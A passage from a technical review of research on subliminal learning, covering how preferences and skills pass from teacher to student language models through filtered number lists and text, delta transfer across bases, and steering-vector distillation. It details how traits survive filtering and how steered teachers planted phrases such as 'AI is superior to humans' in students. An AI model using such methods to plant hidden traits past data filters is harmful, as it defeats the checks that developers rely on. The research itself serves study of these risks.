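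In *GIFT*, Ruan, Du and colleagues (2026) tested another transfer between closely related models, from pre-trained models to their instruction-tuned versions. They trained LoRA adapters on the pre-trained models using 2,000 mathematics problems, then added the adapters to the instruction-tuned versions. Average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks rose from 16.8% to 18.0% for Llama 3.1 8B but fell from 41.3% to 38.0% for Qwen2.5-7B. Fine-tuning the instruction-tuned Qwen directly gave a much lower score, 21.2%. A delta evidently transfers better when its training takes the target model into account. When Ruan and colleagues weighted each training token by the probability that the instruction-tuned model gave it, the resulting adapters brought Llama to 22.0% and Qwen to 42.9%.

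Transferring a delta between separately pre-trained models is harder because their hidden units don't correspond. In *Update Your Transformer to the Latest Release*, Rinaldi, Capitani and colleagues (2025) reorder the delta to match the new model. Each attention layer in a transformer contains several heads that work in parallel, and matching all the layer's units at once could mix units from different heads, which would change what the layer computes. The method therefore pairs the heads of the two models first, by comparing the singular values of their weight matrices, which don't depend on the order of the units. It then pairs the units within each head and applies the same reordering to the delta. The reordered delta improved the new model on the task without further training or data.

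Reordering can only match units one to one, and a newly trained model may spread a feature across several units. *Cross-Model Transfer of Task Vectors via Few-Shot Orthogonal Alignment* (2025) therefore rotates the delta, which lets each unit correspond to a mixture of others. In its experiments with image models, deltas covering all the weights transferred less well than deltas confined to the attention embedding layers or to LoRA matrices. *Gradient-Sign Masking for Task Vector Transport Across Pre-Trained Models* (2025) instead filters the delta using the receiving model's gradients.

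If two models have layers of different widths, a delta from the first can't be added to the second because it has the wrong number of entries. Rinaldi, Panariello and colleagues (2026), in *Transporting Task Vectors across Different Architectures without Training*, measure how the delta changes the first model's activations, align the two models' activations, and solve for a weight change that has a similar effect in the second. They report consistent improvements over simpler methods on image and language models. *Bilinear Coordinate Alignment for Training-Free Task-Vector Transfer* (2026) also aims to reproduce the delta's effect on each layer in a different model.

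So a delta can sometimes be transferred to an unrelated base model, but only after translation, and the most general translation methods preserve its effect on the model rather than its individual weight values. Training on a teacher's outputs resembles these methods, because the student finds its own weight changes to reproduce the effects.

### What should happen when the bases differ?

The first-order argument needs only a small extension to cover different bases. Let J_T and J_S be the matrices of gradients for the teacher's base and the student's, and let Δ be the teacher's delta. Train one student on the fine-tuned teacher's outputs and a control student on the outputs of the teacher's untuned base. With squared error, their first steps differ by η × J_SᵀJ_TΔ. If v is the direction in the student's weights that most increases its liking for owls, the difference changes that liking in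 proportion to

(J_S v) · (J_TΔ)

The first bracket is how the student's numbers would change if it came to like owls, and the second is how the teacher's numbers did change when it learned to like them. The trait transfers if these changes are similar. Models with the same base start with the same associations between owls and numbers. For models with different bases, the product of the two brackets can be positive, negative or close to zero, so transfer should be weaker and less reliable, but still possible.

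### Pythia and OLMo

Tang and colleagues tested this with small language models whose training histories they could control. Pythia-160M has 160 million weights, and the PolyPythia family includes versions of it with different random starting weights, different orderings of the training text, or both. The released versions meant to differ only in starting weights had the same weights as the original model after the first training step, so the team trained replacements.

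Their teachers had real deltas because the team fine-tuned each one on 50 sentences such as "My favorite animal is the", completed with the target animal. Each teacher then continued lists of numbers, and each student trained on 10,000 of the filtered lists. Because these models complete text instead of answering questions, the researchers could measure the exact probability of the animal's name after 50 new sentence openings. Control students trained on numbers from the teacher's base model before fine-tuning.

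Most pairings showed little or no transfer under most training settings, so Tang and colleagues looked for unusually successful runs. For each pair of base models, they found the highest probability that any control student assigned to the animal under any setting. They counted the runs that exceeded this probability, then measured each one's gain over the control with the same settings.

| Teacher's and student's bases | Runs that beat every control | Median gain in those runs (percentage points) | Largest gain |
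|---|---|---|---|
| **Pythia-160M** | | | |
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 | 98.9 |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 | 85.7 |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 | 29.2 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 | 61.1 |
| **OLMo-1B** | | | |
| Same model | 86% | 9.6 | 50.2 |
| Same starting weights, different training text | 37% | 2.1 | 13.5 |
| Different starting weights, same training text | 48% | 3.4 | 14.1 |
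| Both different | 37% | 2.5 | 12.2 |
| **Other pairs** | | | |
| Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M | 18% | 1.9 | 44.8 |
| Pythia-160M and OLMo-1B | 14% | 2.5 | 18.9 |

Chance doesn't explain the successes. The team shuffled the labels of treated and control students 20,000 times, and in each of these rows, no shuffle produced as many successful runs as the real labels. In the Pythia row with both properties different, 5,010 runs beat every control, while 95% of the shuffles gave 586 or fewer. The transfer was also specific. In one set of students from other Pythia models, the probability of "dog" rose by 4.2 points, while no other animal's probability rose by more than 0.1 points.

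The medians leave out the unsuccessful runs, so they understate how much a shared base helps. The Pythia rows also mix four animals in different proportions, which affects the order of the last two rows. For dogs alone, the median gain was 3.3 points when only the data order was shared and 5.6 when both properties differed. When Tang and colleagues compared all the runs, sharing only the data order gave no detectable advantage in average gain over sharing neither. In Pythia, sharing the starting weights helped by about 7 points for dogs, but sharing the fully trained model added another 38.

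OLMo also shows a clear advantage for the same model, but none for the same starting weights, since the differences among its other three rows are too small to distinguish from chance. The OLMo models with the same starting weights had trained on different collections of text, whereas in Pythia only the order of the text changed. That may have moved the OLMo models further apart, but the two sets of experiments also used different animals and training settings.

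Another result suggests that sharing finished weights matters more than sharing a training history. The team retrained Pythia-160M with the same starting weights, data order and version of the training code, but on different hardware, so small numerical differences built up during training. Transfer between the copy and the original was only about as strong as transfer between models trained on the data in different orders. Sharing an initialisation is therefore a much weaker condition than sharing a base model.

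The advantage of sharing the teacher's base depended little on when training stopped. In each of 72 comparisons with Pythia models, the researchers trained two students on the same teacher's numbers, one starting from the teacher's base and one from a different base. In 70 of them, the student that shared the teacher's base had the stronger preference at every point they measured. But the strongest transfer between different Pythia models often came after long training that also made the students worse at predicting ordinary text, so the largest gains in the table may not be typical of practical distillation.

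Some students also learn more from numbers than others, regardless of which teacher wrote them. Tang and colleagues paired teachers and students from 13 checkpoints of a single Pythia training run and gave each checkpoint one score as a teacher and another as a student. The product of the two scores, corrected for how close the checkpoints were, accounted for about 95–98% of the variation in transfer. Teachers made from the 85,000-step checkpoint had a larger effect on students made from later checkpoints than on students made from the same one. If transfer depended only on copying a delta, it should be strongest when the bases match exactly. As with the grafts between OLMo checkpoints, a more fully trained receiving model can make up for a less exact match.

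### Numbers redrawn from the teacher's frequencies

Pythia students need little information to pick up a preference. Tang and colleagues took the first number from each of a teacher's 10,000 replies and counted how often each number occurred. They then took lists written by the untuned base model and replaced every number with an independent draw from those frequencies. The new lists preserved the frequencies of the teacher's first numbers, but no information about how its replies depended on the prompt or how it ordered its numbers.

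In Pythia-160M, students of the dog-loving teacher gave "dog" a probability of 73.0% when trained on its real lists, 45.9% when trained on the redrawn ones, and 1.1% when trained on the untuned base's lists. The redrawn numbers therefore kept

(45.9 − 1.1) / (73.0 − 1.1) = 62%

of the transfer. Across four animals and three Pythia models, the figure ranged from 40% to 92%. For a preference for elephants in four OLMo models, it was only 5% to 36%.

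The particular numbers matter, not just how unevenly the teacher uses them. When the researchers swapped the frequencies among numbers with the same number of digits, transfer fell almost to the control level in five of six comparisons. The comparison with real lists favours the redrawn ones, because these teachers usually stopped after one number, while a redrawn list had about ten and so gave the student more draws from the same frequencies. When the researchers cut the redrawn lists to one number, Pythia-160M kept 29% of the transfer for dogs.

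All the numbers were between 0 and 999, so the frequency table had at most 1,000 entries. A table that size can specify only a tiny part of a delta with millions of entries, yet it was enough to give the student a strong preference. The student may still have moved along the teacher's delta, since the frequencies depend on that delta, but the transfer of the preference is weak evidence of how much else transferred.

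Larger models seem to rely more on the arrangement of the numbers. In GPT-4.1 nano, transfer fell sharply when Cloud and colleagues shuffled a teacher's numbers across its replies, which preserves their frequencies. Schrodi and colleagues later found the same in Qwen and Gemma.

### Matching the teacher's probabilities

When Tang and colleagues switched to logit distillation, students that shared the teacher's base no longer had a consistent advantage. The teachers had learned to prefer an animal from invented documents that described it as widely loved. Preferences for six animals passed between Pythia-160M models through distillation on continuations of ordinary text that the students wrote themselves.

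Transfer also occurred between models of different sizes and families. A preference for bears transferred in 26 of 30 pairings of different models, including Pythia with OLMo and Qwen2.5 with Qwen3. In 13 of the 30, the student learned more from the teacher with a different base than from a teacher made from its own base.

But the outputs in this experiment weren't entirely unrelated to the trait. Although the researchers excluded any continuation that mentioned an animal, the student still had access to the probability its teacher gave the word "bear", including when it was higher than usual. To test whether this mattered, they trained students on only the teacher's ten most likely tokens at each position, after removing 43 tokens that named animals. This sharply reduced transfer within Pythia-160M and almost eliminated it from Pythia-160M to Pythia-410M. Most of the transfer between the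 two models had therefore depended on the animals' names, which both models had learned. Some related words may have remained among the tokens and could explain part of the remaining transfer within Pythia-160M.

### Ordinary text and log-linearity

Transfer between unrelated models also works through ordinary sentences. Tang and colleagues cite two 2026 papers, *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov and colleagues) and *Subliminal Effects in Your Data* (Aden-Ali and colleagues), in which preferences passed between model families through filtered text. Sentences can convey much more meaning than numbers, so tone or choice of subject might carry part of a preference even when the obvious references are gone. Skills may not transfer as easily. In experiments by Dubiński and colleagues, letter counting failed to transfer to a different model, Nemotron.

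Aden-Ali and colleagues propose a mechanism that doesn't depend on shared weights. They start from the observation that language models are approximately log-linear, which means that the log-probability of a reply is close to an inner product of two vectors:

log p(reply | instruction, prompt) ≈ ψ(instruction) · φ(prompt, reply)

The vector ψ depends only on the instruction, and φ depends only on the prompt and the reply. Suppose telling a model it loves owls changes ψ by a vector d. The log-probability of every reply then changes by d · φ(prompt, reply), whether or not the reply mentions owls. Each change may be too small to notice, but a large dataset will contain more of the replies that d makes more likely. A student can fit this pattern by shifting its own ψ in the direction of d, and it then behaves as though it had received the instruction.

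A different model can learn the same preference from the same dataset if its φ arranges prompts and replies similarly. Models trained on similar text plausibly do this, even when their hidden units have nothing in common. Both models must still associate the trait with similar changes in their outputs, but here the association comes from language rather than from shared weights. It is easier to see how this would work for a love of owls than for the links between numbers and owls that one training run happened to produce.

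Transfer between Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M can't be the partial copying of a delta that the hypothesis describes. The two models have different numbers of weights, so the student's delta can't contain a multiple of the teacher's. At least some subliminal learning must therefore work in another way. In the experiments with numbers, though, all but a small part of the transfer appears only when teacher and student share a base.

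A copied delta would explain that difference, but so would a learned steering vector. Each entry of a steering vector applies to a particular activation, so in a model with differently ordered units the entries would apply to the wrong activations.

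## How much of a delta is recovered, and what survives in a part of it?

If a student copies part of its teacher's delta, the copy should show up in its weights. One can subtract the base from both models and compute the cosine between the two deltas. The fraction c in the partial-copy hypothesis also depends on how far each model moved:

c = cosine × (length of the student's delta / length of the teacher's delta)

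Researchers have compared teachers and students this way after training on instructions, mathematics and code. No one seems to have published such a comparison for subliminal learning in language models, though it would take little compute when the teacher is fine-tuned.

Amjith and colleagues come closest, with a method that needs only the student's delta and not the training data. Their "weight lens" projects the delta onto the model's vocabulary to see which words the change favours, and it identified the trait of nearly every student. A trait learned from numbers can therefore be read from the student's weights, but the teachers were prompted rather than fine-tuned, so they had no delta to compare with the student's.

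### Text chosen to carry a delta

Ichinose, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing Instruction-Tuning Datasets with Contrastive Decoding*, tried to put a delta into text on purpose. Their method, CoDIT, compares a post-trained chat model with its pre-trained base and gives each candidate token a score:

score = log(probability under the chat model) − log(probability under the base)

CoDIT then writes the token with the highest score. To keep the text fluent, it considers only tokens whose probability under the chat model is above a threshold, typically 6% of the most likely token's probability. Suppose one token has a probability of 40% under the chat model and 39% under the base model, for a score of 0.03. Another has 4% under the chat model and 2% under the base model, for a score of 0.69. Ordinary sampling from the chat model would draw the first token ten times as often as the second,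 but CoDIT picks the second.

When the delta Δ is small, the log-probabilities change in proportion to it, so

score ≈ Δ · (gradient of the token's log-probability under the base)

Training a student on a token moves its weights along that same gradient, so the score predicts how far one training step on the token will move the student along the teacher's delta. By the earlier first-order argument, training on ordinary responses should also move the student in this direction on average. CoDIT selects the tokens that should move it furthest.

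To check this, Ichinose and colleagues fine-tuned each base model on its chat version's replies to up to 250,333 instructions, then measured the cosine similarity between the new delta and the chat model's delta. They give exact figures for Olmo-3 7B, whose developers released versions from before and after reinforcement learning.

| Teacher | Ordinary responses | CoDIT responses |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction-tuned only | 0.112 | 0.133 |
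| Instruction-tuned, then reinforcement learning | 0.132 | 0.149 |

They also tested three Llama models with 1 to 8 billion weights. CoDIT always gave the higher cosine, by a margin that grew with the amount of data. The cosines were lower for Qwen3-8B. Ichinose and colleagues suggest that Qwen's delta also covers its "thinking" mode, which the training responses didn't include. That fits the projection picture, in which a student can't recover changes that its training outputs don't reflect.

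Even the highest cosine in the table corresponds to an angle of 81 degrees. Some of that alignment may be unrelated to the particular teacher, because the students and teachers all learned to answer instructions. *Knowledge is Not Enough* reports a cosine of 0.03 between deltas that taught different sets of documents to the same base. Training a student on another model's replies to the same instructions would show how much of the 0.11 to 0.15 comes from instruction tuning in general. Number lists have much less in common with the teacher's own training, so they would probably give lower cosines.

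CoDIT also helped when teacher and student came from different families. Llama 3.1 8B scored 44.0 on WildBench, a test of chat quality, after training on Qwen3-8B's ordinary responses, and 48.3 after training on Qwen3-8B's CoDIT responses. The two models' hidden units don't correspond, so the gain can't have come from copying weight changes.

### Similar predictions from different weights

Larger comparisons come from on-policy distillation, in which the student writes the responses and the teacher's probabilities provide feedback on each token. Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prompt Count*, used teachers that had been trained further from the student's exact starting weights. Across 43 checkpoints, the median cosine between student and teacher deltas was 0.069. They also compared how the two models' token probabilities had changed on a fixed set of texts, and there the median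 cosine was 0.859. (The checkpoints include several stages of the same runs, so these are not 43 independent results.)

*OPDArena* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) found the same mismatch. Reinforcement learning raised a Qwen3-4B base model's score on competition mathematics from 26.9% to 36.9%. A fresh copy of the base, distilled from this improved teacher, scored 37.7%. The copy had learned all of the measured skill, but its weights had moved well off the straight line from base to teacher and were still far from the teacher's.

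The length of the student's delta also limits c. In one run described in *Why On-Policy Distillation Sometimes Fails* (2026), the teacher's delta was 0.50% of the length of the base's weight vector, and the student's was 0.098%. The distillation loss still fell to 3.7% of its starting value. If the student had moved straight towards the teacher, c would have been 0.098/0.50, or about 0.2, which is the most it could be. With the median cosine from Wang and colleagues, c would be 0.014.

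Adding 1.4% of a delta to a base model would normally do very little, so the student's component along the delta can hardly explain such similar predictions. For on-policy distillation, this is good evidence against the strict form of the partial-copy hypothesis, in which the student is the base model plus a small share of the teacher's delta. These experiments used mathematics and programming prompts, though, and a student learning from number lists might behave differently.

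### What a small cosine means

These results don't rule out a looser form of the hypothesis. Suppose a teacher's delta has 200 entries, all equal to 1, but only the first affects the outputs. A student whose delta matches the first entry and is zero elsewhere reproduces the teacher's outputs exactly. The cosine between the two deltas is 1/√200, or about 0.07, and c is 0.005.

The student copied the delta's first entry, the only one that mattered, but the test proposed at the start of this report would miss this. Removing the student's component along the delta lowers the student's first entry only from 1 to 0.995, so the trait would remain and the student would appear to have copied nothing. A better measure would weight each direction by its effect on the outputs.

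Comparing predictions does weight the directions in this way, but it can't show whether the student changed the same weights as the teacher. For example, if an output is the sum of two weights, and the teacher raises the first while the student raises the second by the same amount, their outputs match even though their deltas don't overlap. A low weight cosine with a high prediction cosine could therefore mean either that the student recovered the weight changes that most affect predictions, or that it made different changes with the same effect.

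The small cosines measured here are still thousands of times larger than expected by chance. Two random directions among seven billion weights typically have a cosine of about ±0.00001. Madl's student models learned most of their skill despite a first-step cosine of 0.056.

LoRA makes the cosine harder to interpret, because a low-rank delta can't line up closely with one that is spread over many directions. The delta of any weight matrix can be split into singular directions, ordered from strongest to weakest, and a rank-8 student can match at most eight per matrix. Therefore

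highest possible cosine = √(share of the teacher's squared length in its top eight directions)

In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) fully fine-tuned a student on a million number lists from an owl-loving teacher. The top eight directions of the student's delta held 3% of its squared length. If a teacher's delta were as spread out, a rank-8 student's delta could not exceed a cosine of about 0.17 with it, however well the student learned, and a rank-1 student's could not exceed 0.1. The comparison must also use the product BA, since many different pairs of A and B produce the same delta.

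### Trimmed, thinned and one-bit deltas

Deliberately damaging a delta gives some idea of what an imperfect copy might preserve. The simplest way to damage one is to scale it. Xu and colleagues took deltas from training Qwen models on mathematics and multiplied them by factors below and above 1. With deltas from reinforcement learning, the gains in mathematics held over a wide range of factors, and accuracy on seven general tests stayed near the base model's even at factors above 1. With deltas from supervised fine-tuning on written solutions, general accuracy fell faster as the factor rose. Some of these supervised deltas gave better results on both mathematics and the general tests when scaled down.

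Older methods remove or alter individual entries of a delta. TIES trims some entries, DARE deletes entries at random, and BitDelta, a compression method from 2024, keeps only the sign of each entry and a single magnitude for each matrix. If a delta's entries follow a bell curve around zero, we can calculate how close each altered delta is to the original.

| Change to the delta | Cosine with the original | c |
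|---|---|---|
| Halve every entry | 1 | 0.5 |
| Keep the largest 20% of entries | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Keep signs and one average size | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| Delete a random 80%, multiply the rest by 5 | 0.45 | 1 on average |
| Delete a random 99%, multiply the rest by 100 | 0.10 | 1 on average |

The last row has a cosine as low as those from distillation, but the damage may be harmless. Suppose an output depends equally on n entries of the delta. Deleting a random share p and enlarging the rest leaves the output right on average, with a relative error of about

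√(p / ((1 − p) × n))

For p = 0.99, the error is 1% if the output depends on a million entries and about 100% if it depends on a hundred. (This assumes that the network still responds in proportion to entries a hundred times their usual size.) A broad change in style that depends on many weights should therefore survive random deletion better than a change that depends on a few.

The limited evidence on facts is consistent with this, since DARE did worse than plain averaging when Back and colleagues merged their adapters. But merging also causes interference, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of deletion.

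### Keeping only the strongest directions

More recent work mostly reduces deltas by removing singular directions instead of individual entries. In a thesis, Crisostomi argues that this should work because, under standard assumptions, a delta resembles a gradient, and gradients tend to concentrate in a few directions. Crisostomi uses this structure to compress deltas and to reduce interference between them.

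Feng and colleagues applied such cuts to subliminal students. They kept only the strongest one, two or eight directions in each weight matrix and measured how often the student still named an owl as its favourite animal. In some cases they also scaled what remained up to the full delta's length.

| Student | Squared length in top 8 | Full delta | Top 1 | Top 2 | Top 8 | Top 8, enlarged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
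| LoRA, rank 8 | 100% | 100% | 99% | 100% | 100% | not tested |
| LoRA, rank 64 | 47% | 96% | 59% | 73% | 94% | not tested |
| LoRA, rank 256 | 28% | 96% | 28% | 80% | 96% | 98% |
| Full fine-tuning | 3% | 86% | 2% | 2% | 19% | 86% |

In the low-rank student, one direction per matrix carries nearly all of the preference. Nief and colleagues found nearly the same for several animals at ranks below 64. In the fully fine-tuned student, the top eight directions are too weak at their trained size to have much effect. Scaling them up almost sixfold fully restores the preference, so they point the right way. In the intact model, though, the many weaker directions must also contribute. Each row comes from a single training run.

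Other preferences need a few more directions. Feng and colleagues also trained students on a Catholicism-loving teacher's answers to ordinary instructions, after filtering out references to Catholicism. A rank-8 student named Catholicism in 54% of its answers to questions about its preferences. The figure was 8% with one direction per matrix and 29% with two.

These students' teachers were prompted rather than fine-tuned, so the cuts show how a student stores a preference but not what a teacher's delta would lose. Feng and colleagues tested the latter by cutting down the deltas of two fine-tuned teachers. One had learned to count letters, which raised its accuracy from 10% to 93%, and it kept most of that gain with two directions per matrix. The other had learned to answer in French whenever a question contained a female name, and it still gave nearly all its French answers with a single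 direction. But it took about three directions to recover the name's effect on the log-probability of a French answer relative to an English one, so counting answers alone can overstate how complete a cut-down copy is.

Even with only two directions, a rank-2 adapter for a model of this size has room for some 10 million bits. The letter-counting result therefore shows that the skill fits into a low-rank change, but it doesn't show that the skill takes little information.

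In the handwritten-digit experiment, Feng and colleagues trained LoRA students of different ranks on the teacher's auxiliary outputs. With enough noise images, the student's accuracy rose with its rank up to about 16, and over that range it tracked the accuracy of the teacher's own delta cut to the same rank. When they restricted the teacher's delta to a lower rank from the start, the student stopped improving near that rank. At least in this small network, cutting a delta to its strongest directions is a fair model of what a low-rank student learns.

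### What the same damage would do to facts

None of these experiments compressed a delta full of arbitrary facts, but we can estimate how much would survive by counting bits. Tan and colleagues' small model could memorise 3.95 bits per weight when they trained all its weights. A delta reduced to one bit per weight can hold at most that one bit, plus a negligible amount for the sizes. Whatever the compression method, a delta filled to capacity would therefore lose at least about three quarters of what it had memorised, though a nearly empty one might lose nothing. A 1,000-entry phone book, for example, contains 33,000 bits, which would take up very little of a large model's delta.

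Low-rank cuts could be worse for facts than this suggests, because they keep the largest changes and not necessarily the ones that hold the most information. Suppose training on 1,000 phone numbers changes a matrix in two ways. Every example pushes in one shared direction, such as answering with ten digits and nothing else, and these pushes add up to a length of 1,000. Each example also adds a change of length 1 in a direction of its own, which stores its number. The shared direction then holds

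1,000² / (1,000² + 1,000 × 1²) = 99.9%

of the squared length. Keeping only that direction gives a copy with a cosine of 0.9995 and no phone numbers in it. In practice, the shared push weakens once the model has learned the habit, so the imbalance would be smaller. The example still shows why a high cosine, or a well-preserved style, is poor evidence that facts have survived.

### Why a student's copy is not random damage

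Random deletion is equally likely to remove any entry of the delta. In the earlier three-weight example, the teacher's delta was (2, 1, 1). If we delete each entry with probability one half and double the survivors, the third entry becomes either 0 or 2. Over many attempts it averages 1, its original value, and averaging many damaged copies would restore the whole delta.

The student in that example ended at (1.5, 1.5, 0). Its third entry would be zero in every run, because its training output doesn't depend on the third weight, so averaging a thousand such students would still give zero for that entry. To test for this kind of limit, researchers could train many students on different number lists from one fine-tuned teacher and average their deltas. If sampling noise makes each copy poor, the average should have a much higher cosine with the teacher's delta than any single student's delta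 does. If number lists don't reflect most of the teacher's delta, the cosine should soon level off as more students are averaged.

Keeping only a delta's largest singular directions is a closer analogy to what a student recovers, since both preserve a particular subspace. But this method keeps the directions in which the teacher's weights changed most, whereas a student recovers those that most affect the outputs it is trained on. A large change that affects only answers about chemistry would be kept by this method, but it might not show up in lists of numbers, so a student trained on them might not recover it.

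The choice of outputs can make a large difference. Wang and colleagues distilled Qwen3-4B students from two teachers, one trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics and the other on code, using either 48 mathematics prompts or 48 coding prompts. With the mathematics teacher, students scored 46.5% on competition mathematics after the mathematics prompts and 30.9% after the coding prompts. With the code teacher, they scored 24.8% on the same test after the mathematics prompts and 34.1% after the coding prompts. For both teachers, prompts like those in the teacher's own training gave the better result on all four tests.

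## Does the student copy the delta or learn one steering direction?

Most experiments on subliminal learning use a prompted teacher, whose delta is zero, so the student has no delta to copy. Blank and colleagues propose that a system prompt such as "You love cats" shifts the teacher's activations in a roughly constant direction, and that training on the teacher's numbers gives the student a similar shift. They call the general process steering vector distillation. When researchers steer a model with a vector while it writes, a student trained on the text learns that vector.

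This would explain how a student can learn a preference for cats from numbers. Adding a cat vector to a model's activations makes the model favour cats when someone asks about animals. It also changes the numbers the model writes, in arbitrary ways that depend on the model. Filtering the data removes any mention of cats but leaves the changed numbers, which are enough for the student to learn the vector. The student then favours cats when asked about animals.

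### Measuring the two vectors

Each layer of a transformer adds its output to a running list of activations called the residual stream. Blank and colleagues measure how the residual stream changes on prompts that ask for numbers:

teacher vector = average of (base model with the trait prompt − base model with a neutral prompt)

student vector = average of (student − base model), both with the neutral prompt

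The cosine between the student's and teacher's vectors rose steadily during training. It stayed around 0.1 for control students, which were trained on numbers the model wrote under a neutral prompt. Vectors for different traits overlap because they all come from prompts about numbers, so the team also subtracted the average over traits. After this subtraction, each student's vector still matched its own teacher's and was typically nearly orthogonal to the other teachers' vectors.

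### Adding and removing the vectors

Blank and colleagues tested whether the student's vector is enough to produce the preference by adding it to the base model, which then named the favoured animal much more often. They also tested whether the student needs the vector by resetting its activations along that direction to the base model's values while it answered questions. This removed more than half of the preference.

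They also intervened on the teacher while it wrote the training data. When they removed the teacher's vector but kept the system prompt, students acquired almost none of the preference. When they added the vector to a base model without the prompt, students did acquire it. Similar tests worked when the training data was code or paraphrased text, and with several LoRA settings.

The evidence for a single vector is stronger in the teacher than in the student, since removing the student's vector left part of the preference in place. The student tests were also more complicated than "a single vector" suggests. In Qwen, the team measured the student's vector at layer 10 but added it at every layer, and they chose layers and strengths separately for each experiment.

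One of the paper's experiments is especially relevant to the partial-copy hypothesis because the teacher had a delta. The teacher was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, fine-tuned on 400 questions and answers that expressed a love of cats. After nine passes through the data, its students named cats in 19.2% of answers, compared with an average of 67.7% for students of the prompted teacher. Adding the student's vector to the base model reproduced 58% of this weaker preference, and removing it from the student eliminated over 80%. On the teacher's side, removing the vector prevented transfer, while steering a base model with it produced half the usual effect.

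### Which preferences transfer

If students learn a steering vector, a preference should transfer only when its vector can produce that preference in the base model. Blank and colleagues tested this for 16 animals. The more often the steered base model named an animal, the more often students tended to name it, with a rank correlation of 0.75. Steering never produced a preference for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes or frogs, and none of these preferences transferred. Steering worked well for peacocks, but students showed no preference for them after two passes through the data and acquired one only after ten.

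A student can also learn a vector without showing any visible trait. When the team steered teachers with random vectors, which have no obvious meaning, students learned those too. So if a student shows no new preference, that is poor evidence that it hasn't changed.

Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, studied the other preferences that students acquire along with the teacher's favourite. In each of twelve settings, they trained students of 30 teachers, each with a different favourite colour, city, animal or tree. They measured how the probability of every answer in the category changed, which gave 900 combinations of teacher and answer per setting. They then took the activation changes that each teacher's prompt causes, added them to the base model at 30% strength, and measured the same answers. The correlation between the two sets of probability changes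 ranged from 0.35 to 0.81.

The steered model therefore makes some of the students' many mistakes. Across a wider set of experiments, another answer gained more than the teacher's favourite in 75% of cases. Training on numbers from a teacher that preferred vermilion raised the log-probability of "red" by 10.89 but that of "vermilion" by only 0.16. The students evidently copy the preference imperfectly, and related colours can replace the intended one. Zhao and Zhong acknowledge that these correlations don't show that the steering vector causes the transfer.

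### Teachers steered with a known vector

A steered teacher makes the signal easier to follow because the experimenter knows exactly what the student should learn. In *Subliminal Steering*, Morgulis and Hewitt (2026) trained a vector to make the model produce a chosen animal or phrase, then added it to the teacher's activations while the teacher wrote numbers. This gave stronger transfer than a system prompt across Qwen, DeepSeek, Llama and Phi models, and prompting had a clear effect only in Qwen. Steering also slightly raised the probability that students assigned to whole phrases, such as "AI is superior to humans", although students seldom wrote them.

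The student reproduced the teacher's preference, and its activations also shifted along the teacher's steering vector. The shift was largest near the layers where the experimenters had steered the teacher. When they steered later layers instead, the largest shift moved later too. When they subtracted the vector from the teacher's activations, the student's shift generally reversed.

They then froze the base model and trained a single new vector on the number lists. The result had a high cosine with the original vector. When they added it to the model at increasing strengths, GPT-4o could in most cases identify the hidden phrase or animal from the text the model produced. Number lists can therefore specify a direction with thousands of components quite accurately.

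But the same method failed with prompted teachers. Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, found the same problem in two other models, Gemma 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. A single vector trained on a steered teacher's numbers gave students a stronger preference than a LoRA adapter did, but a vector trained on a prompted teacher's numbers gave no reliable preference. LoRA students trained on the prompted teachers' numbers did acquire the trait, so those numbers did contain it.

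They also compared students' activations with a reference vector for cats. Students of steered teachers had a sharp peak in similarity at the steered layer, while students of prompted teachers had none. The missing peak is weaker evidence against the steering account than it seems, because the reference vector came from asking the model to talk about cats. That may not shift activations the same way as telling the model to love cats and then asking for numbers. Blank and colleagues used this second kind of shift as their reference.

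The failure to train a vector is harder to dismiss. A system prompt changes activations by different amounts at different layers and positions. One vector added at one layer may be too simple to reproduce those differences, while a LoRA adapter can learn a separate change for each layer. For prompted teachers, the evidence supports a roughly constant shift better than it supports the claim that one vector accounts for everything the student learned.

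### How far the student moves

Amjith and colleagues measured how much of the teacher's shift their students acquired in Qwen3-VL, a model that processes text and images. They averaged each student's change in activations over text tokens. This constant vector had a cosine similarity of 0.63 with the shift that the system prompt produced in the teacher, and the student moved 26% of the way along the teacher's direction.

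The 26% is the activation counterpart of c in the partial-copy hypothesis. The student's vector was roughly 41% as long as the teacher's (26% divided by the cosine). That cosine is much higher than the weight cosines of around 0.07 from on-policy distillation, although the models and training differ.

Much of that 0.63 isn't specific to the trait, because the six teachers' vectors had cosines of 0.88 to 0.98 with one another. After the team subtracted the average within each category, a student's vector had a cosine of 0.31 with its own teacher's and −0.15 with the other teachers'. Every student was still closest to its own teacher.

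The students trained only on numbers, but the shift also affected how they processed images. In 53 of 56 students, representations of unrelated pictures moved towards pictures of the favoured animal, colour, pattern, style or object. Adding the constant vector to the base model was more than enough to reproduce this movement. Students acquired between 13% (for assorted objects) and 46% (for colours) of the teacher's movement, depending on the category. A uniformly weakened copy would give roughly the same fraction in every category, so the students' shift is closer to a filtered copy.

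The team also used students as the text encoder for an image generator. The prompt "My favorite cute creature" produced cat pictures 8.9 percentage points more often with cat students than with the original model. Students with favourite colours had almost no effect on the colours of generated pictures. The generator takes a dress's colour mainly from the activations at the word "dress", and a small shift spread over the whole prompt doesn't change those enough. Over a set of prompts, adding only the constant vector increased the share of cat pictures by 7.2 points, compared with 5.3 for the cat students.

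A constant vector still only partly describes what these students learned. It accounted for 81% of the animal students' squared change along the direction that represents the trait in images, but only 44% over all directions. The weights also contained some of the teacher's attitude. When the researchers searched for the English word that the weight changes favoured most, they got "disgusting" for all 19 students whose teachers hated an animal or colour, even though such students often did not express the dislike in their answers.

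### A steering vector is also a small delta

The two accounts are less opposed than they first appear, because a change in weights can act as a steering vector. Suppose a layer multiplies its input x by a matrix W, and that every input has the same component s along some unit vector m. The weight change

ΔW = v mᵀ / s

then adds the vector v to every output, since ΔW x = v (m · x)/s = v. If the first entry of every input is 1, for example, adding v to the first column of W has exactly this effect. The change has rank 1, so even the smallest LoRA adapter can represent it. This fits the finding by Nief and colleagues that one singular direction per matrix carries most of the preference at ranks below 64.

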